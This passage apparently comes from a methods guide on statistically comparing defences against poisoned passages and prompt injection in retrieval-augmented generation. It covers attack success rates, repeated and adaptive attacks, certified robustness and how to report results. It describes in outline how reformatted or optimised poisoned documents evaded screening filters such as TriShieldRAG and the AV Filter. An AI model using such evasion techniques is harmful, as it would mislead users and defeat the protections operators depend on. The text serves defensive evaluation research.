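| Better | All four conditions | "B's ASR is 4.0 points lower than A's (95% interval 2.1 to 5.9), and 8.0 points lower under attacks adapted to each defence (3.8 to 12.2). Its accuracy is at most 1.9 points lower." |
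| No worse | The 90% intervals rule out an ASR higher by the margin and a loss of accuracy beyond the limit | "B's ASR is at most 2.0 points higher than A's and its accuracy at most 1.5 points lower, both within the limits set in advance." |
| Unresolved | The intervals are too wide for any other verdict | "The test does not show which defence has the lower ASR. B could be 5 points worse or 13 points better." |
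| Trade-off | One defence has the lower ASR and the other the higher accuracy, and both intervals exclude zero | "B's ASR is 8 points lower (3 to 13), but B answers 6 points fewer questions correctly (2 to 10)." |

"No worse" is a useful result for a defence that is cheaper or faster than its rival. If B clearly has the lower ASR but the test cannot rule out a large loss of accuracy, authors should report the lower ASR and say that B's effect on accuracy is unresolved.

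*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025) reports results that come close to a real trade-off. Its defence, the AV Filter, uses the model's attention weights to score how strongly the answer depends on each retrieved passage, then removes passages with unusually high scores. The table compares the filter with RobustRAG's keyword method on multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA, a set about current events. The model is Llama 2, and the attack plants an instruction in one of ten retrieved passages.

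| Defence | ASR | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 33.4% | 79% |
| AV Filter | 16.8% | 68.8% | 75% |
| RobustRAG (keyword) | 6.0% | 54.0% | 56% |

With one result for each of 100 questions, the exact p-value is at most 0.035 for the gap in ASR and about 0.03 or less for the gap in accuracy without an attack, no matter how much the two defences' failures overlap. But this ASR gap is the widest of the 18 between these two defences in the paper, so it probably overstates the difference. Thirteen of the 18 gaps are below five points, and 100 questions are too few to distinguish most gaps of that size from noise.

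### How large a gap matters

A lower ASR helps only on questions that someone attacks, whereas a loss of accuracy affects all the others. Suppose a share *a* of questions is under attack, defence B lowers the ASR by *g* and accuracy by *u*, and a successful attack does *h* times as much harm as an ordinary wrong answer. B then reduces the total harm if

a × g × h > (1 − a) × u.

If attackers target 1% of questions, and B lowers the ASR by four points and accuracy by one, a successful attack must be about 25 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake for B to be worthwhile. If they target 10%, it only needs to be about 2.3 times as harmful. Operators rarely know how often attackers will target their system, so they can calculate the margin for several plausible rates.

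Kumar and Sahaym use a similar ratio to set a filter's threshold. If missing a poisoned passage is ρ times as harmful as blocking a clean one, expected harm is lowest when the filter blocks every passage whose probability of being poisoned is at least 1 ÷ (1 + ρ). For ρ = 20, that probability is 4.8%. They let the operator choose the ratio and show results for values from 1 to 20. On legal documents with lengthened poisoned passages, their threshold gave a harm score of 2,585 per 1,000 queries, compared with 4,195 for a fixed threshold of 0.5. It made no difference where the filter's scores were all close to 0 or 1.

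### Ten attempts instead of one

A gap of a few points can matter a great deal to an operator whose system faces repeated attacks. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Attempts | ASR of 10% per attempt | ASR of 6% per attempt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6% | 4 points |
| 5 | 41% | 27% | 14 points |
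| 10 | 65% | 46% | 19 points |
| 20 | 88% | 71% | 17 points |
| 50 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

If an attacker makes ten attempts, the defence with the lower attack success rate is 19 percentage points more likely to block them all. With 50 attempts, both defences almost always fail at least once, but the one with the lower rate lets through three attacks on average instead of five.

The formula also magnifies uncertainty about the rates. If an evaluator measured rates of 10% and 6% on 100 questions each, the Wilson intervals are 5.5% to 17.4% and 2.8% to 12.5%. The probability of at least one success in ten attempts could be from 43% to 85% for the first defence and from 25% to 74% for the second. The 19-point gap over ten attempts therefore matters only if the four-point gap in the measured rates is real.

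### Where independence fails

Independence is a reasonable assumption when an attacker targets ten unrelated questions, but a poor one when the attacker tries the same question ten times. In the earlier invented example with an average ASR of 12%, the attack always succeeds on 8% of questions, half the time on another 8%, and never on the rest. The formula gives a 72% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If all ten attempts target the same randomly chosen question, the true chance is 16%, because repetition helps only on the questions where the attack succeeds half the time.

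An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) tests AI agents against such an attacker in 21 scenarios, where an attacking model reads the agent's earlier responses and changes its approach each round. The ASR in the first round alone was 0% to 1%. Putting that rate into the formula would be a mistake, because later rounds build on what the attacker has learned.

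Defences with several layers often rely on independence too. If each of three layers missed 20% of attacks independently, 0.8% would get past all three. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that screens documents as they enter the collection, ranks retrieved passages by trustworthiness and compares the answers of three language models from different companies. The models failed together because they all read the same passages. Agreement between them reached 0.96 while the ASR was close to 99%. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that answering from separate passages, as RobustRAG does, provides more independence than using models from different companies.

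### Does an average matter to an attacker who can choose?

Security researchers have long objected to judging defences by their average performance against a fixed attack. Real attackers look for a defence's weakest point, which an attack written before the defence existed wasn't designed to find. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing image classifiers and other models against manipulated inputs, calls such evaluations "of very limited utility". It explains that existing attacks were tuned against existing defences, so they may fail against a new one for reasons an attacker could easily work around. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to testing language models on a fixed set of attacks.

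Fixed attacks make designs comparable. Both defences face the same poisoned passages, so an evaluator can pair the results by question, and other researchers can repeat the test. A developer who changes one part of a filter can see whether that change helped. With adapted attacks, a gap between two defences may also reflect how much effort went into attacking each one. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which reports on Google's own models, describes fixed attacks as a valuable baseline that often fails to reflect how a resourceful attacker would adapt. Even the 2019 guide treats resistance to fixed attacks as necessary, though not sufficient.

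The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which claims fixed attacks can support. A high ASR under a fixed attack shows that a defence fails, and a paired gap can show which of two designs handles that attack better. A low ASR is weak evidence of security, because another attack might succeed.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) suggests running many attacks and averaging over the best one for each image. For RAG, the corresponding figure is the share of questions on which at least one attack succeeds. Suppose two attacks each succeed on ten of 100 questions. The average ASR is 10%, but an attacker who can use both will succeed on 20% of the questions if the two sets of ten don't overlap. This share can rise but not fall as the evaluator adds attacks or attempts, so both defences need to be tested with the same number of each. *Comparison requires valid measurement*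 argues that many published conclusions about relative safety rest on ASRs that measure different things. Comparing a best-of-many rate with a single-attempt rate would be an example.

Attackers can also choose the question. In a hypothetical test, an attack succeeds on five of ten questions about very recent events and on none of the other 90. Its average success rate is 5%, but the rate is 50% for someone who wants to spread false news. Evaluators can report such groups separately if they define them before the test. The estimates will be rough, since the Wilson interval for five out of ten runs from 24% to 76%. Picking the worst group after seeing the results would exaggerate the defence's weakness on that group. The same selection effect makes the best defence in a table look stronger than it is.

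### What happened when attacks adapted

TriShieldRAG looks almost perfect against a fixed attack but useless against an adapted one that changes only the formatting of the poisoned documents. Mohanty and colleagues used the 100 questions and poisoned passages that Zou and colleagues released for each dataset.

| Dataset and attack | ASR without defence | ASR with TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, fixed | 79% | 1% |
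| Natural Questions, adapted | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA, adapted | 86% | 85% |

Document screening had provided nearly all the protection against the fixed attack, but the adapted documents passed it in all 500 cases. The other two layers did not make up for the loss.

Mohanty and colleagues also conclude that the defence increased the ASR on Natural Questions. They argue that because the 62% varied by less than a point over three trials, the increase must come from the defence rather than the sample. But all three trials used the same 100 questions, so their agreement cannot show how the result would vary with other questions. The unpaired interval for the increase is 6 ± 13.6 points, which is compatible with no increase. Even at the lower end of that interval, the defence reduced the ASR by no more than eight points, so the 78-point reduction under the fixed attack did not carry over.

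The results for the AV Filter are less clear-cut. Against standard PoisonedRAG passages, its ASR averaged 7.3% over three datasets and two models, Llama 2 and Mistral. Against attacks that Choudhary and colleagues optimised to evade the filter, the average was 22% and the highest rate 35%. Part of this rise may come from the choice of questions, because the researchers gave priority to those on which an existing attack had already succeeded against an undefended system. The adapted tests also used only 20 questions per dataset, so the 35% represents seven questions and has a Wilson interval of 18% to 57%.

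The sample was small because optimising one passage took up to five hours, and the slowest set of 20 questions took 4.3 days on a single high-end graphics processor. The attacker needed access to the language model, the retriever and the documents, which many real attackers would not have. These attacks targeted the AV Filter, so the results are not a basis for ranking it against RobustRAG, which was not tested against an attack adapted to its design.

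Kumar and Sahaym had the same difficulty with their filter, which let through 97.7% of poisoned passages when the attacker could query it. They then tested the same passages on the other filters, but those results give only a lower bound on the success of an attack tuned to each filter. A fair comparison tests every defence against an attack adapted to it, with each attack allowed the same number of queries or the same computing time.

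Testing a defence against one adapted attack may not be enough, either. Deleting the target question from the poisoned passages raised the miss rate of Kumar and Sahaym's filter by 42 points on financial questions but by one point on medical questions. Matching the poisoned passages' length to that of clean passages raised it by 98 points on medical questions and by one point on financial ones. An evaluator who tried only one of these changes could have missed the filter's weakness on one of the two collections.

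If an adapted attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attack may be poor. Evaluators can check that the retriever still returns the altered passages and that they still contain the false claim. Mohanty and colleagues went further and stopped the experiment unless every document evaded the screening it was meant to evade. A successful attack also needs careful interpretation. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) develops attacks on 13 defences for image classifiers and similar models, but it does not claim that the underlying techniques have no merit, only that a convincing case for them requires a strong adaptive evaluation.

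### What certified accuracy adds

Testing can only show that the attacks someone tried did not succeed. For some questions, RobustRAG also offers a proof that no attack of a certain kind can make the answer wrong. Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls a limited number of the retrieved passages, typically one in ten, and may write anything in them.

Multiple-choice questions show how such a proof works. A malicious passage that enters the top ten pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine one, so nine genuine passages remain. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage alone and takes the most common answer. Suppose six of the nine genuine passages lead to answer X and three to answer Y. The attacker can add one vote to Y, which still loses six to four. If X is correct, the system will give the correct answer whatever the malicious passage contains. In general, the leading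 answer is safe if it is ahead by more votes than the attacker controls.

Free-text answers need more steps. For the keyword method, the certification procedure sorts the keywords from the genuine passages into three groups:

- keywords frequent enough to be kept whatever the attacker does
- keywords too rare for the attacker's passages to rescue
- keywords in between, which the attacker can include or leave out.

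The procedure then has the model write a final answer for every possible selection from the in-between group. It certifies the question only if all these answers are correct. Fifteen such keywords give 32,768 selections, so the procedure counts any question with more than 15 as uncertified without checking the answers.

On RealtimeQA, Xiang and colleagues report an accuracy of 71% without an attack and a certified accuracy of 38%. The guarantee for each certified question is proven, so it has no sampling error as long as its assumptions hold. But the 38% is an estimate from a sample if it is used to describe questions of this kind in general. With 100 questions, its Wilson interval runs from 29% to 48%. A gap of a few points between two certified accuracies therefore needs the same paired test as any other gap.

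A system may resist every real attack on an uncertified question even though no one can prove it, so a defence with lower certified accuracy may have a weaker proof rather than weaker protection. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker controls more passages than the proof allows, as in the usual PoisonedRAG test, which uses five poisoned passages per question. *ReliabilityRAG*, by Shen, Imana and colleagues, also proves robustness only under certain assumptions, and lists dependence on the model that detects contradictions as a possible limitation.

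### Choosing a defence without claiming a win

Someone who has to install one of two defences may reasonably act on evidence that is too weak for a published claim. In the earlier invented test, where the ASR was 14% for A and 10% for B, the gap is not significant, but B has about an 80% chance of being the better defence. If both cost the same and do equally well on ordinary questions, it is reasonable to install B.

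The health economist Karl Claxton made this argument about medical treatments in *The Irrelevance of Inference* (1999). He held that decision-makers should choose the option with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not its lead is statistically significant. In his view, uncertainty matters for the separate decision of whether to collect more evidence.

If the operator knew for certain which defence was better, the expected ASR would fall by a further 0.5 points, according to a rough calculation using a normal approximation based on the two rates. If the operator expects attacks on 10,000 questions, that is about 50 fewer successful attacks, to be weighed against the cost of a larger test.

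There are good objections to applying this rule everywhere. If A is already running, replacing it takes work and may introduce new faults. If the choice is hard to reverse, waiting for better evidence has a value that a comparison of expected benefits leaves out. The 80% was also calculated as if nothing was known about the defences beforehand. It is too high if B's developers tuned B on the test questions, and it does not apply to attacks that the test did not include.

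A published claim has to meet a higher standard because its readers face different consequences if it is wrong and cannot see which comparisons the authors left out. Requiring a p-value below 0.05 is one way to set that standard, but a fixed threshold has problems. Under McNemar's exact test, six discordant questions to none is significant and five to none is not, although the evidence is almost the same. The threshold also stays the same however large the gap is and however much harm a wrong conclusion would do. The American Statistical Association warned in 2016 against basing conclusions or decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

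The argument for keeping a threshold is that authors who set none can call any lead a win after seeing it. Dekel and colleagues, for example, apply p ≤ 0.05 to all their comparisons, so they cannot relax it for a favourite result. The four conditions at the start of this section also set a threshold by requiring a 95% interval that excludes zero. Printing the interval lets readers apply a different standard and see whether the gap could be too small to matter.

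### A model results table

The numbers in this table are invented. Before the test, the evaluator chose a three-point margin for the ASR and a two-point limit on the loss of accuracy. A positive lead means B did better. The brackets show 95% intervals, except for the lead in accuracy, where the "no worse" test uses a 90% interval.

| Measure | Questions and repeats | Defence A | Defence B | Discordant results favouring B / A | B's lead in points |
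|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, fixed attack | 1,000 questions, one answer each | 10.0% (8.3 to 12.0) | 6.0% (4.7 to 7.6) | 70 / 30 | 4.0 (2.1 to 5.9) |
| ASR, second run | Same questions and poisoned passages, new answers | 10.2% (8.5 to 12.2) | 5.9% (4.6 to 7.5) | 72 / 29 | 4.3 (2.3 to 6.3) |
| ASR, attack adapted to each defence | 300 of the questions, chosen at random, one answer each | 30.0% (25.1 to 35.4) | 25.0% (20.4 to 30.2) | 45 / 30 | 5.0 (−0.6 to 10.6) |
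| Accuracy without attack | 1,000 questions, one answer each | 72.0% (69.1 to 74.7) | 71.4% (68.5 to 74.1) | 27 / 33 | −0.6 (−1.9 to 0.7) |
| Clean passages removed | 5,000 passages, five per question | 3.0% (2.4 to 3.6) | 3.4% (2.7 to 4.1) | 60 / 80 | −0.4 (−1.0 to 0.2) |

The table lists the second run separately because it adds no new questions. A's two runs should differ only by chance, so comparing them also provides a simple check. Kaplan made the same check on 40 versions of language models, and the 95% interval for the difference between two runs excluded zero for two of them, the number expected by chance. The intervals for removed passages come from resampling whole questions, because the five passages for a question are related.

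The discordant counts are the number of attacks that succeed only without the defence and the number that succeed only with it. Both are included because a defence can prevent many attacks and still not lower the attack success rate (ASR), as Dahal and Xiong found. Readers can also use them to recalculate the intervals and apply McNemar's test.

An accurate summary of these results would be: "Against the fixed attack, B's ASR is 4.0 points lower than A's (interval 2.1 to 5.9), and its accuracy is at most 1.9 points lower. Under attacks adapted to each defence, it is unclear which has the lower ASR (interval for B's lead −0.6 to 10.6 points)." The results don't support a claim that B lowers ASR by at least three points, because the interval for the fixed attack starts at 2.1. An 80% chance of confirming a five-point lead under the adapted attacks would require about 785 questions instead of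 300.
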